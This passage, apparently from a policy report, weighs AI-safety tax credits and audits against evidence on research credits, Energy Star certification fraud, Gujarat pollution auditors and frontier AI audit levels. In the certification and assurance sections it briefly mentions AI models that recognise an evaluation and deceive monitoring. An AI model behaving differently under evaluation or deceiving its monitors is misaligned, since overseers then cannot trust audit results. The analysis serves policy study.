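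Large British businesses are a closer comparison for frontier developers than a restaurant persuaded to claim by an adviser, and their error rate is far lower. HMRC estimates that 1.3% of the money they claimed in 2023-24 was claimed in breach of the rules. That estimate comes from experienced staff who reviewed the files of 106 claims, and it replaces an earlier figure of 0.8% that was based on assumptions. Outright false claims by large companies therefore seem to be uncommon. But an examiner of a safety credit would have to decide what kind of research a project was, whereas HMRC's staff had to decide whether it was research at all. The error rate also excludes windfalls, because those claims follow the rules.

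### Baselines

Legislators can try to exclude windfalls by setting a baseline, an amount of spending a company must exceed before it earns anything. The British relief covers all qualifying research, with no baseline, while the US research credit covers only spending above a base amount. Under Haykel's version, a developer must exceed last year's spending but then earns 25% on all of this year's.

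If a developer raises its safety spending from $40.0 million to $40.1 million, it would earn a credit of 25% of the full $40.1 million under Haykel's calculation, or just over $10 million. A 25% credit on the increase alone would be $25,000. If the developer would have spent the original $40 million anyway, each new dollar of safety research costs the government about $100 with the credit on total spending and 25 cents with the credit on the increase.

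The requirement to spend more than last year strongly affects a developer that was about to cut its safety budget. One that planned to go from $40 million to $39 million would gain about $10 million by spending slightly over $1 million more than it intended. The requirement has almost no effect on a growing developer, because pay rises alone could lift its spending above last year's. The next table shows a developer whose total research budget grows by half each year, with 5% always going to safety. The credit doesn't change these plans, so every payment is a windfall. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

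| Year | All research | Safety research | 25% of all safety spending | 25% of the increase | 25% of spending above last year's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 40 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1,200 | 60 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 90 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Paying only for the increase reduces the windfall by two-thirds but leaves $12.5 million over two years. It also weakens the incentive to do more. An extra dollar of safety research this year earns a 25-cent credit but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. For a company that keeps growing and treats $1.10 next year as equal to $1 today, that lost credit is worth about 23 cents now, so the net reward for the extra dollar is only about 2 cents.

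Haykel's version creates a different timing problem. A developer might have spent $39 million last year and plan to spend $140 million over the next three. If it spends $40 million, $60 million and $40 million, it earns $25 million in credits, all in the first two years, because its spending falls in the third. If it spreads the same total as $46.5 million, $46.7 million and $46.8 million, it earns $35 million. The developer gains $10 million by delaying part of a large project, even if the project would have been more useful sooner.

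A fixed baseline, such as spending in the year before the law passed, would restore the full 25-cent reward. However, a fast-growing company's spending soon far exceeds such a baseline. With a baseline fixed at $40 million, the developer in the table would still collect $12.5 million in the third year for research it had already planned.

The last column of the table uses a baseline that grows with the company. A developer earns the credit only on safety spending above the share of its research budget that safety received the year before. It therefore gets no credit just for growing, and the credit rewards the shift from capability to safety that ARI wants. But a developer can raise the share just as effectively by relabelling $10 million of capability spending as safety spending as by moving researchers to safety work. The Chinese programme also sets its threshold as a share, and companies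 there met it partly by relabelling spending.

### Safety and capability research

With most research credits, the difficulty is in separating research from ordinary business. A safety credit would also require separating safety research from other AI research, and AI developers themselves may not know where the line is. The same people may do both, using the same chips and methods.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, covered better ways to train models with human feedback. In the best-known version, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. Researchers first developed this training as a safety technique, but it also makes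 a chatbot more helpful and therefore easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues conclude that no clear boundary separates safety research from capability research.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training of this kind, which makes its model both less likely to help a criminal and better at following ordinary instructions. A 25% credit pays $2.5 million if the company attributes 10% of the cost to safety and $10 million if it attributes 40%. An accountant could defend either percentage. The developer could also satisfy Haykel's baseline by raising the percentage from 40.0% one year to 40.1% the next.

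Arbel cites studies which found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general capability, so a developer could present a better score as proof of its safety research when it had only built a more capable model.

The ordinary US research credit covers both safety and capability research, so a developer that claims it would already have payroll and project records for its capability work. To claim a safety credit as well, it might only have to describe some of those projects differently. A bill would need to specify whether a developer could claim both credits for the same spending.

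The British and Chinese results give some support to Arbel's argument that elaborate schemes to divert a safety subsidy would be irrational. Large British businesses rarely make claims that break the rules, and InnoCom companies seem not to have invented expenses or falsified sales figures.

But relabelling is cheap. If advisers charged $1 million to reclassify $40 million of research, and the developer received a $10 million credit for it, the developer would gain $9 million without moving any researchers or chips. That credit may be too small to make a research director reorganise a laboratory, but a tax department will readily fill in a form to get it. Reputation is also a weak deterrent, because tax returns are confidential and a generous reading of a vague category is not a scandal. Most of the incorrect claims in Britain showed no signs of fraud.

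A narrower credit would be harder to abuse. Delaney and colleagues identified three areas in which companies had published few or no papers and had little incentive to do more: the deliberate creation of small misaligned models for study, the risks that arise when AI systems interact, and new designs that are safe from the start. Together these areas made up about 4% of the papers. A credit limited to such areas would pay for less work that companies already planned, but it would also exclude valuable research that is profitable. Companies' priorities may have changed since mid-2024, so the list would need regular revision.

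Even with a good list, an examiner could not detect relabeling by repeating the Chinese test and looking for a fall in other spending. If a developer moved $10 million of real work from capability to safety, as the credit's supporters want, its reported safety spending would rise by $10 million and its other research spending would fall by the same amount. The accounts would be identical if the developer had only changed the labels. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor would need project plans, staff assignments and computing logs from before and after the credit began.

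## Studies of subsidies for certified products and sites

A credit for buyers avoids part of the relabelling problem because the government subsidizes a purchase and doesn't have to decide which spending counts as research. Arbel's precedent is American support for energy-efficient appliances, much of which depended on the Energy Star label. Since 1992, manufacturers have been able to use this label on products that need less energy than ordinary ones. Economists have measured how many buyers changed their choice because of a subsidy tied to the label, and government investigators have tested how easily a product could earn the label.

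### Buyers who needed no subsidy

In 2009 Congress gave the states about $300 million for rebates on household appliances with the Energy Star label. Houde and Aldy studied the effect in *Consumers' Response to State Energy Efficient Appliance Rebate Programs* (2017), using sales records from a large national retailer. States started their rebates at different times and chose different amounts, so the economists could compare sales in weeks with and without a rebate while allowing for national trends. The average rebate was 12% to 15% of the price, slightly more than the 10% in Arbel's example.

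Houde and Aldy estimated the windfall by comparing the number of rebates with the rise in sales of labelled appliances. If 100 customers claimed a rebate and sales rose by 30, the other 70 would have bought a labelled appliance at that time anyway. Some of the extra sales came from customers who shifted their purchase by only a few weeks, mostly by waiting for the rebate to start.

| Appliance | Would have bought a labelled one at the same time | Would have bought a labelled one, perhaps a few weeks earlier or later | Switched to a labelled one | Public cost per kilowatt-hour saved |
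|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators | 71.5% | 92.0% | 8.0% | $1.10 |
| Clothes washers | 69.3% | 90.5% | 9.5% | $0.21 |
| Dishwashers | 70.6% | 85.9% | 14.1% | $0.46 |

Efficiency programmes run by electricity companies cost about $0.06 per kilowatt-hour saved on average. The rebates were much less cost-effective, mainly because labelled models already made up 46% of refrigerator sales and 75% of dishwasher sales in early 2009.

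The rebates also encouraged people to buy bigger appliances. A large refrigerator can use more energy than a small one and still qualify for the label, and customers who switched to labelled models tended to choose larger ones. Their refrigerators used about 12% less energy than unlabelled ones, but switching to a similar model would have saved close to 20%.

Judson Boomhower and Lucas Davis studied a Mexican subsidy for refrigerators and air conditioners by comparing households on either side of its eligibility thresholds. Houde and Aldy say the windfall in that programme was similar to the one they found in their own study.

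The American estimates come from one retailer, and the windfall shares come from the 13 states that recorded where customers shopped. For AI, it matters more that the rebates lasted only 26 weeks on average and that the calculations leave out any change in what manufacturers offered. Arbel's argument depends on such changes, and a permanent credit might influence sellers in a way that a short rebate could not.

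### What a 10% credit per token would pay for

No AI service yet has the kind of certificate Arbel proposes, so any calculation needs assumed market shares. Suppose businesses spend $1 billion a year on AI services with or without the credit, and the credit shifts a quarter of the spending on uncertified providers to certified ones.

| Certified share before the credit | Certified share after | Annual cost of the credit | Part paid for unchanged purchases | Cost per dollar of spending moved |
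|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | $40 million | 50% | $0.20 |
| 50% | 62.5% | $62.5 million | 80% | $0.50 |
| 80% | 85% | $85 million | 94% | $1.70 |
| 95% | 96.25% | $96.25 million | 99% | $7.70 |

If customers already spent 80% of their money with certified providers, $80 million of the $85 million would go to purchases they were making anyway. Even this may be optimistic, because it assumes the certified share rises by five percentage points. In Houde and Aldy's data, a $100 rebate raised the labelled share of refrigerators and clothes washers by about two points while it lasted. With a two-point rise, the credit would cost $82 million and move $20 million of spending to certified providers, a cost of $4.10 for each dollar moved.

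Moving a customer to a certified AI service improves safety only if that service is safer for what the customer does. An accounting firm that switches may avoid some errors, but its switch doesn't stop a criminal from using an uncertified model, and the people most likely to misuse AI have the least reason to care about a tax credit.

The effect on providers could be much larger. If a company with $100 million of uncertified sales passed the audit, its customers could receive $10 million a year in credits, and the company might capture some of that money by raising its prices. So it would have reason to spend up to $10 million a year on meeting the standard. For a provider with $20 billion of eligible sales, the credits would be worth $2 billion a year, far more than the $10 million credit in ARI's example. That could be enough to pay for a delay or a large safety programme.

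The credit gives providers no reason to exceed the audit's standard, however, though the payments continue. Once every provider has passed, the credit is just a 10% discount on AI. Customers get a larger credit if they use more tokens or choose a more expensive model, much as the appliance rebates helped people buy larger refrigerators. A provider with $2 billion at stake also has a strong reason to find an easy way to pass.

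### A petrol-powered alarm clock

When the states began paying their rebates, most manufacturers could certify their own products for Energy Star. For *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009), the EPA Office of Inspector General bought 120 labelled electronic products, two each of 60 models, and had a government laboratory test them. All the products met the standard except two printers of the same model.

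The inspectors also tested 30 products without the label, and 18 of those met the standard too. Two unlabelled audio and video products used less standby power than 38 of the 40 labelled ones. The label was accurate, but buyers could learn little from it about which products were more efficient. The EPA normally aimed to set its standards so that only the top quarter of products qualified. An AI certificate that most providers could already earn would have the same weakness, even if every audit were honest.

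Honest manufacturers had kept the Energy Star label accurate, but the government had few defences against dishonest ones. Between June 2009 and March 2010, GAO investigators working on *Energy Star Program* (2010) set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and sought the label for 20 invented products. Officials approved 15, rejected 2 and had not responded about the other 3 when the investigation ended.

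One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system had accepted its plausible energy figures, and probably nobody read the description. Another was an air cleaner, pictured on the fake company's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Officials approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. They questioned a dehumidifier that appeared to be 20% more efficient than any approved rival, but accepted an email confirming the figure.

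Only 4 of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials rejected a ventilating fan because the designated testing organisation had no record of it, and a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. They asked whether an air cleaner met an outside laboratory's safety standard but never checked with the laboratory. They did not respond to the submission for the fourth product, a string of decorative lights, which included results from an invented laboratory. Requiring outside evidence therefore helped only when officials checked it.

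GAO tested only how products obtained the label, not the checks on products already in shops. Its results show that a company willing to lie would probably have obtained the label, not that three-quarters of real labelled products were fraudulent. Several of the invented products would have qualified their buyers for tax credits or state rebates.

### Certification and tests of products on sale

EPA ended self-certification for Energy Star products in January 2011. A manufacturer must now have its product tested in a laboratory that EPA recognises, and an independent certification body must approve the results before the product can carry the label. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* notes that a manufacturer can still use its own unaccredited laboratory if the testing is witnessed or supervised.

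Certification bodies also test products after they go on sale. According to Energy Star, they must test at least 10% of models each year in many categories. The EPA can nominate up to half of the models tested, and the certification bodies choose the rest at random. If a product fails, its manufacturer can dispute the result but may have to remove the label and show how it will control the remaining stock.

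EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that certification bodies tested 1,218 models in 2023 and that the agency disqualified 74, which it describes as 94% compliance. ACHR News' *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013) implies a similar rate, 93%, for 2012. Both figures come from after the 2011 reform, so they don't show whether it worked.

Earlier tests allow a rough comparison. In a pilot programme launched in 2010, the Department of Energy (DOE) had laboratories test 239 labelled models of household appliances and water heaters, most of which had presumably earned the label under the old rules. In a first test of one unit per model, 18% missed the standard by more than 5% (DOE 2012). After further tests of some models, the department referred 10% of the 239 to EPA for action. The next table compares these results and the inspector general's with 2023 figures for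 similar products.

| Products | Under the old rules | In 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators, freezers, washers, dishwashers, room air conditioners and water heaters | 24 of 239 models referred to EPA (10%) | At most 6 disqualified, 189 tested (3%) |
| Monitors, printers, audio and video | 1 of 60 models failed (2%) | 3 disqualified, 161 tested (2%) |

The appliance figures fit the view that independent certification helped, while electronics had little room to improve. But the comparison is rough, because standards and test methods changed, a referral is not the same as a disqualification, and some models that EPA disqualified in 2023 had failed in an earlier year. Recent failure rates are also higher because EPA often nominates products from manufacturers with poor records.

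Certification alone does not ensure that products meet a standard. According to ENERGY STAR's *LED Lamps Original Equipment Manufacturer Performance Assessment* (2022), certification bodies tested 1,498 independently certified LED bulbs between 2015 and 2020, and EPA disqualified 14% of them. Among manufacturers with at least five tested bulbs, the disqualification rate ranged from zero to 67%. One manufacturer had 37 of its 100 tested bulbs fail.

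EPA responded by testing more bulbs from manufacturers with poor records and requiring the brands they supplied to tighten quality control. The disqualification rate for LED bulbs fell from 18% in 2017 to 11% in 2020. EPA had earlier used the same approach with compact fluorescent bulbs, whose disqualification rate fell by a third between 2013 and 2016. Four of the five worst manufacturers then did not certify any compact fluorescent bulbs under the next standard. EPA had no comparison group, so better technology may explain part of the improvement, but the departure of most of the worst manufacturers suggests that repeated testing put pressure on them.

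These checks worked as well as they did because laboratories can measure energy use with a fixed procedure, and testers can buy the same products that customers do. Rivals can also buy and test them. After competitors complained about LG's refrigerators, the Department of Energy ordered the company to remove the label from some models by January 2010.

A certification body can also buy access to an AI service without telling the provider that it is for a test. It could then check whether the model on sale still refuses dangerous requests, though not how well the developer protects the model's weights. The results could still be distorted. GAO cites findings that appliance manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate measurements of energy use, and AI models that recognise an evaluation pose a newer form of the same problem.

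Another difficulty is that a provider may replace an AI model in less time than the 6,000 hours, about nine months, it takes to test how well an LED bulb lasts. Withdrawing a certificate would also be more complicated if many companies had built products on the same model. EPA has a similar problem on a smaller scale when several brands sell the same bulb, and it notifies all of them if the bulb fails.

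### Flags for safe workplaces

Governments can also reward certified organisations with recognition instead of money. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs the Voluntary Protection Programs, in which workplaces that meet its standards receive a flag and a listing on its website. Arbel cites these workplaces' injury rates, about 50% below industry averages, as evidence that visible honours work.

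That difference could exist even if the programmes had no effect. Suppose half the workers in an industry are at sites with 2 injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half are at sites with 6, for an average of 4. If only the safer sites join, their rate is already 50% below average when they join. This selection effect is likely here because the programmes mainly recognise employers whose injury rates are already below their industry's average.

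A fair test would follow sites from before they applied and compare them with similar sites that did not join. If injuries per 100 workers fell from 2 to 1.5 at the sites that joined and from 2 to 1.8 at the others, the programmes might have prevented 0.3 injuries per 100 workers. That benefit would be much smaller than the gap of 2 between the joining sites and the original industry average. Arbel cites no comparison of this kind. Researchers would also need an independent count of injuries, because a site that could lose its flag has a reason to record fewer.

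By one estimate, the benefits of the Baldrige award, a federal prize for quality management, are roughly 820 times its costs. That estimate is persuasive only if it excludes improvements that companies would have made without the award. Arbel uses the award as a model for a presidential medal in AI safety, which perhaps three organisations would win each year.

Selection matters less for a medal than for a tax credit because a medal costs the public very little. If the government paid every workplace with a below-average injury rate, it would pay half the industry in the example for safety records those workplaces already had. Arbel would also require medal winners to publish some of their safety practices or tools, which could help other developers even if the winners had done nothing new to earn the medal.

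## Experiments and field studies on auditors

A company that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the auditor who decides whether to grant it. The most thorough study of how this arrangement affects auditors' honesty is *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers changed how auditors got their clients and their pay, then measured whether the auditors' reports became more accurate and the factories cleaner.

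### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, sample its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the court required auditors to have relevant degrees, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and made firms that file false reports liable to lose their licence. But plants still hired and paid their auditors directly.

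Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors could not have taken all the required samples. The regulator distrusted the audit reports and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

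- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning. Auditors knew that these back-checks might happen.
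- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, so the economists could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

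Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. Auditors reported levels between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. A false figure just below the limit keeps a plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously low. If plants had really aimed for that range to save money on pollution control, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster.

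The table covers eight air and water pollutants. The figures for the new system follow from the economists' estimates of how much it changed each share.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 36.7% | 17.9% |
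| Just below the limit, according to back-checks | 9.7% | 9.4% |

The gap between reported and real compliance shrank from 28.8 percentage points to 5.4, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. An influx of firms that were already more honest therefore can't explain the drop.

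### Cleaner factories

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution again and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. For one measure of organic waste in water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a limit of 30 at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The economists tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

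Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants probably improved most because they faced the greatest risk of penalties once the regulator could expect accurate reports. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half received a closure warning or lost their electricity or water in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

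A tax credit for passing an audit would instead put pressure on developers just below the standard. A factory that cut its pollution from twelve times the limit to six times would still fail and earn no credit. Legislators could pay part of the credit for meeting lower standards, though the auditor would then have to resist pressure at several pass marks.

### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

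Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately, but they found some evidence about individual parts. Pollution readings in audit reports jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy began to affect pay, although something else could have changed then. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

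The parts also depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still skip the sampling. If plants choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency still win clients, even with some back-checks. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, an honest auditor loses money.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) looked at payment in a much larger set of audits, but without an experiment. Global brands hire auditors to check their suppliers for child labour, blocked fire exits and other violations. The study compared audits of the same factory under different conditions, using 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

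Audits listed 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand paid, about 5.9 instead of 6.5. They listed 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Better-trained teams listed more, about one extra violation for every seven additional training courses. Nobody rechecked the factories, so some of the audits with fewer violations may have been accurate. Brands usually decided who paid. Managers said the choice didn't depend on a supplier's record, but it wasn't random.

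In a newer experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés separated the firm's choice of auditor from its payment to the auditor. Participants played auditors and firms under three arrangements, in which the firm had no role in hiring the auditor, only paid the auditor, or both chose and paid the auditor. To make the payment hard to overlook, the researchers had the firm click a button to send it while the auditor waited.

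Auditors were more lenient when the firm had both chosen and paid them, especially when the evidence suggested bad practices. When the firm paid them but did not choose them, they were no more lenient than when it did neither. Auditors chosen by the firm did not think better of its practices, so they seem to have been returning a favour rather than deceiving themselves.

If this result holds for real audits, a developer could safely pay for its own audit as long as someone else picked the auditor. But in the supply-chain study, suppliers seem to have rarely chosen the auditor, and audits they paid for still listed fewer violations, which gives some reason for doubt. Real auditors may also hope for years of work from a client. It is therefore safer if the developer neither chooses nor pays the auditor, but taking away the choice should come first.

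### Competition for customers

When clients can choose their auditor, having more auditors to choose from can lead to more lenient audits. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 sites in New York State, mostly private garages, from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete on price, but they could attract customers by passing their cars. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage could earn far more from a regular customer's repairs than from the test.

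Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for location and the cars' age, mileage and model. Since only 7% of cars failed, one more rival led a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

Garages do not choose their locations at random, but three comparisons suggest that competition was the cause:

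- Sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- The effect appeared in cars from 2000 or earlier, which were easier to pass fraudulently because of a looser testing rule, and almost disappeared in newer ones.
- Garages in their first year, which needed to win customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

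The effect of one more rival is small compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, which Bennett and colleagues cite, estimated that testers fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed an older test that was easier to manipulate. Limiting the number of auditors would therefore not be enough to make them strict.

The first few rivals seem to matter most, however. Bennett and colleagues estimate that the first rival has about three times the average effect, and that pass rates keep rising until about the sixth. They also cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that credit ratings rose after a third agency entered the bond-rating market. That market is more like frontier AI than car inspection is, because a few agencies rate large companies that pay them. If a government increased the number of AI auditors, they might become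 more lenient unless it also stopped developers from choosing among them.

### How a tax credit changes the auditor's position

A developer that fails a voluntary audit may lose some of its reputation or a few customers, and it may be able to keep the result private. If a tax credit depends on the audit, the developer also loses the credit. In the earlier example, the credit was worth $50 million and the audit cost $2 million. A developer that expected to fail an honest audit could pay a lenient auditor three times the usual fee and still keep $44 million of the credit.

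A developer might not need to pay an auditor extra to be lenient. If the developer would otherwise pay the same auditor $10 million in fees over five years, the auditor risks losing that money, and any consulting work for the developer, by being strict. Short and Toffel, in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, reviewed studies of several kinds of auditing and found that auditors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with a client or can sell it other services. A law could ban auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit, but auditors would still hope for repeat business.

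An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would be too small to offset this. The most accurate auditors there earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate, or 39% of the average fee. The same percentage of a $2 million fee is about $780,000, less than 2% of the credit. To outweigh what a developer could offer, the penalty for passing an unsafe developer would have to be much larger, such as losing several years of fees or the right to audit anyone. As in the model by Bova and colleagues, this penalty would deter auditors only if the government could find out what they missed.

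Stricter auditing could also reduce the number of applicants. In Gujarat, plants that failed to submit an audit risked closure, yet about 30% of the plants in the sample submitted none in a given year. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to submit one. Developers can legally decline a tax credit, so those with the weakest safety work might not apply. This would save the government money, but it would leave the developers of most concern without an audit.

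### Auditing a handful of developers

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms produced 340 reports, or about eight each. If six frontier developers applied for a credit and only three auditors were qualified to examine them, each auditor would have two clients on average. Losing one would cost an auditor half its income from these audits, compared with about an eighth in Gujarat, so the pressure to please a client would be much greater.

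Having a government assign auditors, rather than letting developers choose them, could still work with so few developers. Duflo and colleagues needed hundreds of plants to measure the effect of their reform, but assigning auditors doesn't require that many. With only three auditors, however, the government might struggle to find one that had not recently advised the developer or one of its rivals.

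The auditor would also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Where this takes a lot of time and effort, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year. But auditors seem to become more lenient in long relationships with clients. A single, non-renewable term of perhaps three years would let the auditor use what it learned for longer without giving it a reason to seek the client's favour. A time limit alone is not enough, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were filing false reports.

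Back-checks of AI audits would need a different design. If each of six audits a year had a 20% chance of being repeated, there would be a 26% chance that the government repeated none of them. It could instead repeat all six for $2 million each. The total of $12 million would be 4% of the $300 million spent on six $50 million credits. Finding enough qualified people would be harder. Gujarat used colleges that never competed with the auditors they checked. With three AI auditors, a firm might have to check a rival that would later check it, so both could have a reason to be lenient. Government staff would avoid that conflict if the agency could recruit and keep them.

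In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutants at the same outlets, and the accuracy score averaged nine of these measurements. But two competent, honest AI auditors could disagree about whether the same security controls were adequate. If pay depended on agreement, the first auditor would have a reason to predict the back-checker's opinion instead of giving its own. Back-checks are better suited to tests that someone can repeat exactly, such as tests on a stored copy of the model the first auditor examined.

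Pooled funding is easier to arrange. But if the government deducted the cost of audits from the credits it paid, only developers that passed would contribute, and the pool would shrink whenever auditors were strict. Charging every applicant in advance would avoid this, but if six companies supplied all the money, they might still gain influence by threatening to leave a voluntary scheme. The Gujarat experiment did not test this risk, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. Paying auditors from general tax revenue would remove the risk, at a small cost compared with the credits.

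Having few auditors could make audits more accurate. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation gives auditors a stronger reason to be accurate in concentrated markets. An AI auditor that passed a developer shortly before a serious accident might lose all its clients. But they add that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets do not keep reporting reliable without government oversight.

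Gujarat's regulator also had powers that a tax authority lacks. In the year before the experiment, it had the electricity or water cut off at about 10% of the sampled plants, so owners had good reason to fear an accurate report. If an AI developer failed its audit, a tax authority could withhold the credit but not stop the developer from releasing the model.

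## What audits of AI developers have been able to check

Even an auditor that the developer neither chose nor paid can certify only what the evidence supports. The evidence about AI developers is good on simple matters, such as whether a developer has a safety policy, but much weaker on how likely its models are to cause serious harm, which is what the public most wants to know.

### Five things an auditor could certify

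| Finding | How an auditor would check it | Reliability today | Link to harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has a safety policy | Read it | High | Weak, since the company may ignore it |
| The developer followed its policy | Compare it with test logs, release records and interviews | Fairly high for the decisions the auditor samples | Moderate, if the policy is demanding |
| Security controls work | Try to break through them | High if the auditor finds a weakness, lower if it finds none | Strong for theft and misuse, weak for a model's own errors |
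| The model behaves well in tests | Run the tests many times | High for the tests, uncertain for ordinary use | Strong only if the model behaves the same way in use |
| Overall risk is low | Weigh all the evidence | Low | Strongest |

The findings that bear most directly on the public benefit tend to be the hardest to verify. This ranking is a judgement, because nobody has measured how often AI auditors get each kind of finding wrong.

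A tax credit has to be based on a finding that a second auditor would probably repeat and that the IRS could defend in court. The existence of a policy meets that standard but isn't enough to justify a credit. A credit could more plausibly depend on whether the developer followed its policy and whether its security controls held up under attack. The government would have to set minimum contents for the policy, because otherwise a developer could write one that is easy to follow. Test results could be an extra condition. The public would like to pay for low overall risk, but that finding is the least suited to a yes-or-no payment.

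### Levels of assurance

The fullest plan for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. The paper is nevertheless frank about what audits would miss. It proposes four levels of assurance and describes their costs as very uncertain.

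| Level | Time | Access | What it would miss | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, computing records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
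| 3. High | Years | Every model and any record, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to have at least a limited audit, and the leading companies to reach moderate assurance soon. Their dates for the higher levels of assurance depend on heavy investment that had not begun when they wrote.

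The fees are small compared with the credits in the earlier examples. A $1 million audit would use up a tenth of a $10 million credit. A bigger problem is that auditors at the two cheaper levels assume the developer is honest. They can catch mistakes and sloppy work but are unlikely to catch fraud, and a tax credit gives developers a new reason to deceive them. If Congress settled for moderate assurance, it would have to rely on penalties and clawbacks to deter lies the audit could not detect.

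An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. A developer may have dozens of models, including customised versions for large customers and internal ones with fewer restrictions. If it could choose which to submit, it would submit the best behaved. A law that met the RAND Forecasting Initiative's definition could therefore leave the riskiest model unexamined. Similarly, a company can protect its public service well but leave the computers that store its model weights exposed.

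Audit results also go out of date quickly. A developer can change a model's instructions, filters or access to other software without changing the model itself, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, major releases when they happen, and the behaviour of the live service continuously. A tax credit runs on an annual cycle, which suits only the governance review.

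At the end of 2025, audits fell well short of this plan. Most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read its answers. They usually did a single assessment under a confidential contract, examined models rather than how the company was run, and had access only because the developer chose to give it.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has already tried basing a rule on the easiest finding in the ranking, that a document exists. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups, but the law does not require any particular result.

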